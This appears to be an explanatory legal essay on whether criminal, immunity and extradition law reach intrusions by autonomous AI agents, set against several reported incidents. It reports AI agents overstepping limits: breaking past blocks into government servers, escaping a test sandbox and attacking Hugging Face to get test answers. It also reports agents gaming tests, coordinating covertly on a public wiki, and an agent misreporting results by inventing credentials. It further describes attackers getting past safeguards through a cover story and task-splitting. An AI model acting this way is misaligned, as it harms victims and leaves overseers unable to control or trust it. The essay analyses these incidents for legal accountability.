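# Can espionage, immunity and extradition law reach harms caused by autonomous AI agents?

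## The legal problem and the questions to ask in order

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions on computers with little or no step-by-step human direction. It can search a network, write and run code, log in with a password it has found and copy files. A person who does these things without permission can be guilty of unauthorised access, theft of trade secrets or, where a government's secrets go to a foreign power, espionage. Other rules determine whether a court may try the suspect and whether another country will hand the suspect over. All of these laws apply to persons. Since 2025, AI agents have broken into real systems, sometimes on human orders and sometimes without being told to, and lawyers disagree about who, if anyone, has committed a crime.

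An AI agent usually has a developer, the company or person that trained the model, and an operator, the company or person that started the agent and could stop it. One company is often both.

### Conduct and state of mind

Most serious offences have two parts. The conduct element is the act or omission that the law forbids, such as entering a computer without authorisation or passing on a classified document. The mental element is the intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence that the offence requires. A prosecutor normally has to prove both against the same defendant. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that most ordinary American criminal statutes require the defendant to have known the facts that made the conduct criminal, but not that the conduct was against the law. To be guilty of helping with somebody else's crime, a defendant must also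 have wanted the crime to succeed.

The mental element varies widely between offences. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case that the guide recounts, the defendant kept two powerful dogs despite repeated warnings and some thirty incidents, and the dogs then killed a neighbour. The state's supreme court held that awareness of endangering another's life was enough for murder on a theory of implied malice, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Knoller wanted the death. Indiana prosecutors took a similar approach when they charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

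Homicide law can thus apply to people who knowingly ran a risk. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is much harder to apply to them because it punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. It does not obviously cover a company that was careless with its software.

### Why the software cannot be the defendant

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties and to appear in court as a party. Human beings have it, and the law extends it to companies and states but not to software. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that without legal personality an AI agent cannot hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor has to prove that the person or company that deployed it had them.

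The same lack appears in every branch of law that a spy case involves. A prosecutor cannot charge an AI agent, a victim cannot sue it, a foreign ministry cannot expel it, and no state can extradite it. Police can seize the server it runs on and a company can delete it, but these are measures against property and can hurt only the owner.

An American appeals court has now applied this point to hacking law. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops on a customer's instructions, after telling the company that its AI products were not welcome on Amazon's site. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the central finding that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".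 The statute's "whoever" covers only individuals and companies. The court held that the customer had accessed Amazon's site, because the requests came from the customer's own browser and never from Perplexity's servers.

So a person always does the accessing, and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) remarks that the hard part is working out which person. The court confined its ruling to the facts before it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists among the open questions whether the line between tool and person will hold as AI agents become more autonomous. Because the statute says "whoever", a court seems unlikely to treat software as a person under it. The main uncertainty is which person did the accessing in those intrusions that nobody ordered. Amazon's case doesn't settle this, because there a customer gave the order.

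The word "agent" can cause confusion here because it already has a legal meaning. A legal agent is a person or body with authority to act for another, as an estate agent does for a landlord. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, thinks the comparison is apt, since a user delegates tasks to an AI agent much as a client does to a lawyer, except that a developer has also set limits on what the AI agent may do. The comparison describes delegation fairly but is misleading as law, because a legal agent agrees to act, owes duties to the client and can go to prison, and none of this is true of software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of agency law, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Intelligence services also call a recruited informant an agent, so "source" is the safer word for that person.

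### The classic spy case

A foreign government's intelligence officer, the handler, recruits a source with access to secrets. The source copies documents and gives them to the handler, who sends them home. Aldrich Ames, an officer of the Central Intelligence Agency, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985. He pleaded guilty to espionage in 1994 and went to prison for life. The United States also expelled Aleksandr Lysenko, a counsellor at the Russian embassy whom it identified as Moscow's intelligence chief in Washington, but did not put him on trial.

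The two outcomes differ because different bodies of law governed the two men's cases. Espionage statutes cover both the source and the handler, and liability depends on what information changed hands, what each person knew or intended, and whether the information was meant for a foreign government. Diplomatic immunity protects the officer under embassy cover. The host state can expel an accredited diplomat but cannot try one unless the diplomat's own government agrees. Extradition law covers fugitives. Had Ames reached a third country, Washington would have had to ask that country to arrest and surrender him, under a treaty and for a crime that both countries recognised.

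Corporate criminal liability developed to deal with employees who break the law in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In American federal law, the company is then criminally liable for the employee's crime. A company has no mind, but the doctrine still presupposes a guilty human being whose intent the law can impute to the company. *Operational Agency* (2026), a study of culpability in AI systems, points out that this makes it a poor precedent for punishing something that cannot think.

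Every role in these stories belongs to a person with a state of mind, a nationality and a place of residence, and the rules use all three. An AI agent can do the source's job without betraying anyone, because it breaks in from outside and owes the victim no loyalty. It can also do much of the handler's job, choosing targets and sorting what it has taken. The only person left may then be someone giving brief instructions, and sometimes there is no such person.

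### Three test cases

How much this matters depends on who is behind the intrusion, and three cases cover the range.

- **Case A.** A state directs an AI agent to break into a computer system and take protected information.
- **Case B.** An AI agent run by a known company breaks into somebody else's system, although nobody at the company told it to.
- **Case C.** An operatorless agent, meaning an AI agent whose operator cannot be found or no longer exists, breaks into a system.

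Cases A and B have real counterparts. Case A resembles the campaign against roughly thirty targets that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attributed in November 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Just Security recounts in an article on cyber competition. Case B resembles the intrusion by an OpenAI research system into an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. Case C comes from the theoretical literature. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses what happens when an AI system does harm and has no identifiable human owner, and Krook considers a user whose intent is unknown because they stay anonymous. These problems differ slightly, since the anonymous user may be guilty and may still turn up, while an operator who has died or dissolved will not.

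*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) adopts a related distinction from Hayward and Maas between crimes with AI, where a human uses it as a tool; crimes against AI; and crimes by AI, where the AI's own deviation produces the unlawful act. Case A is a crime with AI. Case B, if it is a crime at all, is the clearest example of a crime by AI.

### Does autonomy open a gap?

One camp says that an AI agent's autonomy does not remove human responsibility. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion piece by Anna Collard of the security company KnowBe4, argues that an agent may choose its own technical steps, but an organisation decided beforehand what it could reach, which tools it had and what limits it was under. The piece holds that the people who made those decisions are accountable, and that statutes on unauthorised access still apply when software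 performs the act. Australian academics argued similarly in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), after an OpenAI system had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nishan Mills of La Trobe University warned that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way for institutions to shed responsibility, and Jacqueline Boaks, an ethicist at Curtin University, insisted that a human must be responsible. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that Australia ought to prosecute OpenAI over the Medicare intrusion.

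The other camp begins with the elements of the offence. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make lots of money and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user intended no crime, and the developer did not foresee this use of the software. The agent carried out the scheme but is incapable of intent, and any humans it hired are guilty only if they knew what they were part of. The conduct is criminal, but possibly nobody had the mental element the offence requires. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines whose behaviour their makers could not predict. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues more narrowly that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act.

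The first camp argues more convincingly about who should be held responsible than about what a prosecutor could prove. Collard concedes that autonomous systems complicate the question of intent. Collard would ask whether the company understood what the AI agent could do, whether it imposed suitable restrictions, whether the intrusion was foreseeable and whether the company took reasonable steps. These questions are about carelessness. Proof of carelessness would help a victim in a civil suit, or a prosecutor with an offence of recklessness to charge, but it would not show that anybody intentionally accessed anything. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer to the owner of a tiger in an unlocked cage, in Associated Press' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). The comparison is good but has the same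 limit as *Knoller*, where the charge was homicide, which does not require proof of intentional access.

Krook's argument also has a weak point, because it relies on nobody having foreseen the crime. That was easier to claim before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google one after another disclosed break-ins of this kind. A company that now repeats such a test with the same safeguards has been warned that a break-in could follow. Krook also proposes closing the gap with offences of recklessness and strict liability (liability without proof of fault), which suggests that the problem lies more in how legislatures have defined the crimes than in autonomy itself.

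Each camp could cite the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal liability on the company's part and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. The law therefore reached someone, but *Operational Agency* concludes from the case that blame may fall on the nearest human regardless of how much control that person had. In Case B, no human is in a position comparable to the backup driver's.

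The dispute is mostly about case B. In case A, Krook regards the guilt of a user who orders a crime as straightforward, and autonomy changes little. In case C, there may well be a guilty person, but no one can identify them. Case B differs because the gap in responsibility can remain even when all the facts are known, a possibility that Just Security also notes. American officials seem to accept this in practice. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, told Congress in September 2026 that the bureau should pursue people who create such models intending to commit a crime, an approach that would not reach most versions of case B.

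### The order of the questions

A prosecutor, a government lawyer or a victim has to take the issues in a certain order, because each answer limits the next. Nobody can look for a guilty mind before knowing whose minds to consider, and a country that receives an extradition request will want to compare the offence charged with its own law. A victim suing for damages must still answer the first question but can often skip the second and third.

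1. Who ran the AI agent? This is tracing, the factual work of finding out which system acted and who operated it. Security specialists call it attribution, a word better kept for the legal rule by which an act counts as the act of a company or a state. Case C may stop here.
2. Which offence fits what happened? Unauthorised access covers most break-ins. Espionage offences ask for more, usually a certain kind of information and a foreign principal, the foreign government or body that stands to benefit.
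3. Whose state of mind counts? The candidates are whoever gave the AI agent its task, the operator's staff and the developer's staff. Case B is hardest at this point.
4. Does the company answer, either through one of its employees or for its own failings?
5. Does immunity block the case? Diplomatic immunity protects accredited diplomats. State immunity keeps one state's courts, with exceptions, from judging another state, and functional immunity protects officials for what they did in an official capacity. Case A, easy until now, becomes difficult.
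6. Will another country surrender the suspect? Extradition normally requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both countries. Under the rule of specialty, the requesting state may then try the person only for the offences for which surrender was granted.
7. What remains when nobody can find an operator? Without a defendant, the authorities can still try to stop the software, cut off the machines and money it uses, and repair the damage.

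## Establishing what the AI agent did and who ran it

Since 2025, investigators have traced several intrusions by AI agents to the group or company behind them. The decisive evidence usually came from an AI company's records, even when that company had caused the intrusion. The incidents differ widely in how much of the agent's activity a human had ordered, which is what a prosecutor most needs to know.

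### Case A: espionage with people at the decision points

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly thirty targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A handful of the intrusions succeeded, and the attackers obtained login details, system configurations and internal data, which Claude had sorted by intelligence value.

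Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People picked the targets and later stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorise the use of stolen credentials, and make the final decision on which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack.

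Those few minutes would help a prosecutor more than the percentages, because each approval was a decision about a particular system or set of data, made by a person who had Claude's findings available. The group's cover story would also help, because people with real permission to test those systems would not have needed to disguise the work. Its members told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

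There is much less published evidence about the state's role. Anthropic names no ministry, unit or officer, and it gives no reasons for connecting the group to China's government. Over ten days it banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who may know more. Anthropic could see only what went through Claude. It found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, but it would not have seen what those teams did with other tools.

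### Case B: the Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research team had an internal model do online research into a harmless subject, public spending on medicine. After being blocked repeatedly, the AI agent tried other ways to get the information and gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, publishes figures on health spending. The agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. The Australian government made the incident public on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in New York (*Press conference*, 2026).

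Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds detail from almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The break-in happened at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

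OpenAI told the Australian government about the break-in twelve weeks after it happened, in an email to Services Australia on 10 September. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective search through billions of test and training runs. The company sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI apologised on 29 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company said it had delayed telling the government so that it could investigate and give a full account.

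No one at OpenAI is known to have ordered the break-in, and the company seems to have been unaware of it until August. That helps its staff against a charge that requires intention, but much less against a complaint of carelessness. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI says its present monitoring would have detected the activity and triggered an urgent review by staff, which its monitoring in June evidently did not do. Albanese said the government would take urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police.

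Besides Medicare, OpenAI's agents breached the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported that a model had also gathered non-public fire statistics from the New South Wales parks service. Accounts of a further incident conflict. Information Age reports that, according to the tabled documents, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare shortly before it turned to Medicare. OpenAI decided that this incident did not meet its threshold for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". A failed attempt can still be a crime, so a prosecutor would want the underlying records as well as the company's classification of them.

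### Hugging Face and the other disclosures

People had ordered the AI models that attacked Hugging Face to hack, but not to target Hugging Face. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into computer systems. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and had given them no direct internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its production systems to get them.

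Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI came forward on 21 July and wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. But Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's staff first noticed signs of it on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face's announcement and several days after the attack had ended. Both statements can be true, but if Reuters is right, OpenAI ran a hacking test for days without noticing that it had spread to the internet, which would be relevant to a court deciding whether the company was careless.

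OpenAI's contacts with American agencies look milder. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had used publicly available information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and from the Census Bureau. It found no use of the commission's credentials and no access to non-public information. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) also reports that Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases.

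Several of OpenAI's competitors made similar disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, which it has not named. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which countries' laws its agents may have broken, or whether the victims want to sue.

In most of these incidents, one company was both developer and operator. One exception involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Scientific American reports that AI agents in one of the institute's cybersecurity exercises took unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Most of the behaviour came from an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a little from one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The operator was therefore part of the British state, and the developers were two American companies that had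 not started the exercise.

### Case C: a hypothetical

In Case C, which is invented, somebody rents servers in three countries under a false name, pays in advance and starts an AI agent on them. The agent uses an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without the developer's involvement. Nobody logs in to the accounts after the first week. Some months later, the agent enters a defence contractor's network, copies documents about a weapons system and posts them on a public website, where a foreign intelligence service can read them. Investigators find the documents and eventually the servers, but not the person or any record of what the person told the agent to do.

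An intelligence officer covering their tracks would leave this evidence behind, and so would a hobbyist who set the agent a vague task and then lost interest or died. The public posting does not show which of them ran the agent. A spy might use a public website to pass documents on, but an AI agent might equally use one as storage, much as OpenAI's models stored data in a stranger's account during the Hugging Face attack. No one can show that a foreign service read the documents or was ever meant to.

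None of the incidents disclosed by December 2026 matches case C. The nearest is some of the activity that Transluce found on sites of the Justice and Commerce departments and of five American states. Huamani and Burke report that the laboratory called this activity "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". But an agent's operator may know all about it even when outsiders cannot tell who the operator is. Transluce also described agents that used sites in unintended ways and sometimes broke usage policies, which is much less serious than stealing defence documents. The Hugging Face attack looked like case C to outsiders for five days in July, until OpenAI came forward.

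The lack of a known example is weak evidence that none exists. Services Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI searched its own records and wrote to the agency. An agent without an operator has no company to make that search, so the victim would have to notice the intrusion without help.

### From the logs to a person

Tracing normally starts with the victim's network logs, which record connections and commands on its machines. Hugging Face used AI to read more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and rebuilt the timeline in hours instead of the usual days. It ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines because the commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands. The analysis established what the intruder had accessed and which credentials it had taken. It did not identify the intruder, and Hugging Face could not tell whether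 the attacker was using a commercial or an open-weight model.

If the logs are missing or incomplete, the conduct element is in doubt. Many espionage offences depend on the kind of information taken, so a prosecutor needs to show which files the intruder copied in order to prove that they were secret. Delay makes this harder because organisations delete old logs, and the twelve-week interval in the Medicare case is long enough for that to be a real danger.

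An internet address in the logs leads to a hosting company or some other service, which should have records of who opened the account, how they paid and where they logged in from. If the service is abroad, police will usually need a foreign government's help to obtain those records as evidence. In case C, they would need help from three governments, and each might provide only the address of the next server.

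AI agents can also leave a false trail without anybody intending it. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models used other people's exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services, relaying traffic through one and storing data in another. Forlini adds that the agents launched the main attack from a system that a customer of Modal Labs, a technology company, had left unsecured. An investigator who had stopped at the account records would have accused a bystander. If the trail ends in a false name, there is nobody to charge or sue.

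The provider that runs a commercial model for customers may hold better evidence than the victim or the hosting company: the instructions that people typed and the model's replies. These records can show the approvals and the cover story in case A, and the innocent question in case B. Without them, a prosecutor may be able to prove who started an AI agent but not what that person wanted from it, which makes the mental element very hard to establish. An open-weight model running on rented servers leaves no such records with its developer, so investigators have to rely on any that the operator kept on those servers.

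Even when provider records exist, they can be wrong. In case A, Claude automatically documented the whole campaign, including the credentials harvested and the data taken. But Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made data up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. An entry recording the theft of a document therefore does not prove the theft until someone has checked it against the victim's logs.

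A further difficulty in case B is that the company with the records is also the potential defendant. OpenAI offered Services Australia supporting evidence, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, is helping with a separate forensic investigation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Outside review is better than a company's unsupported word, but the reviewers still rely on the access the company gives them, and a prosecutor would want the power to demand the rest.

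Volunteers have shown how far tracing can go without those records. According to Fortune (2026), independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found that AI agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a private message board for roughly two months. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had traded answers to a timed test there, and describes them as "believed to be OpenAI's". Such a belief is a good reason to question a company but would not be enough to convict it.

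The last step is to link an account or organisation to a named person. Several people may share a login, and a spy may have used somebody else's identity. In case A the public evidence identifies only a group. That may be enough for a government to accuse another government, but a criminal court needs a defendant and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators also need to establish whom the person worked for, because both the foreign principal in an espionage charge and any claim to immunity depend on it. In case B the public evidence identifies only "OpenAI's research team", although the company presumably knows who wrote the task. A victim can sue a company without that name, and some ways of prosecuting a company do not require it either. Extradition, however, requires an identified person, so it cannot be used against a research team or a group known only by a label.

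### Which AI did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law must establish what an AI agent did and who ran it before it can hold anybody accountable. They think this is unusually hard because an AI has no body and can copy itself, split, merge with others and vanish, and because what looks like a single AI agent is often a group of running copies of several models.

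"An AI" can mean several things, which is part of the trouble. A model is a set of files. Each time someone runs it, they create an instance, a working copy with its own task and its own memory of what it has done. Other software may join many instances into one AI agent, as in case A, where the attackers' framework assigned separate instances of Claude to scanning, testing credentials and extracting data. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, compares the puzzle to Pando, a grove of aspens whose trunks look like separate trees but share the same genes. Whether Pando is one thing or many depends on why someone is asking, and the question is harder if a cutting is planted far away. An investigator would face a similar question if an AI agent copied itself to a second server before its operator shut down the first.

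Identifying the model does not identify the operator, because different people can use the same model. The attackers used Claude to carry out most of the espionage campaign, and Anthropic's investigators then used Claude extensively to analyse it.

Hundreds of agents can take part in a single attack, as in the one on Hugging Face. According to METR's report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. The test was meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The question of which one broke into Hugging Face may have no useful answer, since one agent could find a weakness, another could exploit it and others could copy the data.

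For most legal purposes, there is no need to identify which of the 700 agents did what. OpenAI ran them all, so Hugging Face could sue the same company either way. When a single operator runs all the agents, Arbel and colleagues' question matters less to a victim or a prosecutor than who that operator is.

Establishing what each agent did and who ran it matters a great deal when several agents are involved. Suppose one company's AI agent finds a contractor's password and leaves it on an open message board, and another company's agent uses it to copy the documents. This is plausible, since anyone could edit the German wiki. Neither agent has done everything a prosecutor would have to prove, neither operator knew about the other, and the instances responsible may have shut down within minutes. To charge either operator, investigators would have to match each step to an instance, each instance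 to an operator, and each operator to an instruction. If they can't, each company can plausibly blame the other's software.

Arbel and colleagues would deal with this in advance, through registration. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) outlines their plan for "A-corps", legal entities that AI agents would run and humans would own, with the owners' names disclosed. The plan relies on AI agents' need for computing power, which an A-corp would hold in its own name. That could make registered operators much quicker to trace. The person in case C rented servers under a false name, so the plan would help there only if hosting companies checked customers' real identities or refused those who had not registered.

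## Hacking offences and the search for a guilty mind

Unauthorised access is the simplest offence to consider when an AI agent breaks into a computer, because a prosecutor need not show that the information was secret or that a foreign government stood to gain from it. But in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, the basic offence requires intention, so someone who was merely careless or reckless about the break-in has not committed it.

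### What the three statutes require

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* lists seven categories of conduct prohibited by the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code. Of these, section 1030(a)(2) best fits data theft. Its closest equivalents are section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code.

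| Offence | What the person must do | What the person must intend or know | Maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 1030(a)(2) | Access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access, and obtain information | Intend the access | One year in prison, or five if aggravated |
| UK, section 1 | Cause a computer to perform any function | Intend to secure access to a program or data, and know that this access is unauthorised | Two years |
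| Australia, section 478.1 | Cause unauthorised access to restricted data, or unauthorised modification of it | Intend to cause the access or modification, and know that it is unauthorised | Two years |

The British conduct element is the easiest to prove, because starting a program on one's own machine is enough, even if the break-in fails. The Australian element is also broad, because a person "causes" access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and running the AI agent that broke in would surely qualify. However, the data must be "restricted", meaning protected by an access control system. American courts have reached a similar limit. Ropes & Gray's client note cites a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting publicly available data from a website is not access "without authorization". No one therefore commits a crime when an AI agent downloads published Medicare statistics, and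 the trouble in June began when the agent reached the non-public files.

The mental element in American hacking law is stricter than it looks. Congress first punished people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information. In 1986 it changed the word to "intentionally". The Senate committee explained that the access had to be the person's "conscious objective", because it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless entry.

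The Justice Department has added its own charging policy, which requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant "was aware of the facts that made the defendant's ..." (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). An engineer who knew that a server belonged to a stranger, and that the stranger had given no permission, would meet this test. The policy also covers people who are allowed to use only part of a system. If an employee's AI agent opened a colleague's folders, for example, the department would charge the employee only if the folders were closed off by code or configuration, not just by a rule in the staff handbook, and the employee knew the relevant facts.

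Recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, appears in all three countries' laws, but it relates to the harm that follows the unauthorised act. The CFAA punishes a person who intentionally enters a computer and then recklessly damages it. Section 3 of the British Act covers a person who knowingly does an unauthorised act and is reckless about impairing a computer. Section 477.2 of the Australian Code similarly covers a person who knowingly makes an unauthorised change to data. None of these offences applies to someone who was reckless about whether a break-in would happen.

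### Who did the accessing?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned whether the defendant accessed a computer at all, a question that comes before intention. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's shopping assistant from Amazon's systems. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" of a CFAA violation because Perplexity had carried on after Amazon sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Amazon's customers had agreed to let the assistant into their accounts, but in the judge's view their consent could not replace Amazon's.

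The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit had held a company liable for continuing to operate on Facebook after being told to stop. When Perplexity appealed, the Ninth Circuit looked more closely at how the assistant worked. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. The customer's browser then sends the requests to Amazon. Access means entering a computer system, and the court did not think receiving screenshots and sending back instructions amounted to entry. Power Ventures' own systems, by contrast, had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook.

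The court also invoked lenity, the rule that doubts about a criminal statute favour the defendant. As Ropes & Gray explain, the court worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users of AI-assisted browsers into criminals. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime statute failed too, although that law defines access more broadly.

The decision of 4 August lifted the injunction and sent the case back to the district court. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling is the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the CFAA, but it addresses only whether Amazon was likely to succeed, based on an early record, and it binds only courts in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers.

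The Ninth Circuit's ruling may not protect the companies in case B. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result could change if the company had more control over the agent, or if its servers communicated directly with the victim's. Both seem true of the OpenAI incidents, since OpenAI's own staff set the tasks and no customer's browser made the requests. A court could follow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning and still find that OpenAI, or the researcher who started the run, had accessed the Medicare portal.

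The court did not have to decide whether the access was intentional, because Amazon had failed to show that Perplexity accessed anything. Perplexity's customers meant to enter Amazon's site, but OpenAI's researcher wanted figures on medicine spending and, as far as anyone knows, never meant to enter the non-public part of a government server. Treating the AI agent as a tool identifies a person who used it, but does not establish that this person intended the access.

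Perplexity would also have found it harder to dispute access in Britain or Australia. In Australia it is enough to contribute substantially to access, and sending navigation instructions might well do that. A British court would ask only whether the company had caused some computer to perform a function. In both countries, the argument would turn to intention and knowledge sooner.

### A user orders the intrusion

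Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an American law firm's advice to clients, covers three situations that differ in what the user wanted. In the easiest, the user tells an AI agent to break into a particular network. The firm expects courts to treat the agent as a tool and the user's intention as the intention behind the whole intrusion.

A prosecutor could also rely on the doctrine of innocent agency, under which a person who commits a crime through someone else (the "agent") who is not responsible for it is guilty as if they had done it themselves. Krook recounts the old English case of *Saunders & Archer*, in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. She knew nothing about the poison and was not guilty, but Saunders was guilty of murdering the child.

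The doctrine has to be extended slightly to cover software, since the innocent party has traditionally been a human being. American federal law doesn't need this extension. Under section 2(b) of title 18, anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it directly is punishable as if they had, and the act need not be carried out by a person. The British and Australian hacking offences don't need the doctrine either, because they are defined in terms of what a person causes to happen.

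Innocent agency attributes the act to the person who set it in motion, but that person must already have the guilty mind, as Saunders did when he meant to kill. The same condition limits perpetration via another, the first of three models that Hallevy (2010) proposed for crimes involving AI in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*. Kingston (2018), summarising the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, compares the AI to a dog ordered to attack and the programmer or user to the owner who gives the order. The model works for case A but not for case B, where nobody gave the order.

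A user can be guilty without directing each step. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer by guessing passwords and exploiting software flaws. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris argued that he had not meant to do damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991) an appeals court upheld his conviction, because the statute then in force required proof that he intended the access, but not that he intended the damage. An operator who launches an AI agent to break into computers is in much the same position, no matter how many of the later choices the software makes.

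The spy's guilt is harder to establish if the agent goes further than its orders. Suppose a spy tells it to get into a defence contractor's email, and it also breaks into the contractor's law firm. Under the American doctrine of natural and probable consequences, an accomplice who helps with one crime can also be guilty of a second crime committed by their partner, if the second was a natural or probable result of the first. The law firm break-in could plausibly be such a result, but the doctrine requires a partner who committed the second crime, and an AI agent cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would do better to argue that the spy's original intention was broad enough to include the law firm.

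English law has moved away from the doctrine. Krook cites a 1985 rule under which an accomplice was guilty of a further crime if they foresaw it as possible, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intention. This may matter little for hacking, because under the Computer Misuse Act the intention need not be directed at any particular computer, program or data. A spy who wanted the agent to get in wherever it could would have intended the break-in at the law firm as well.

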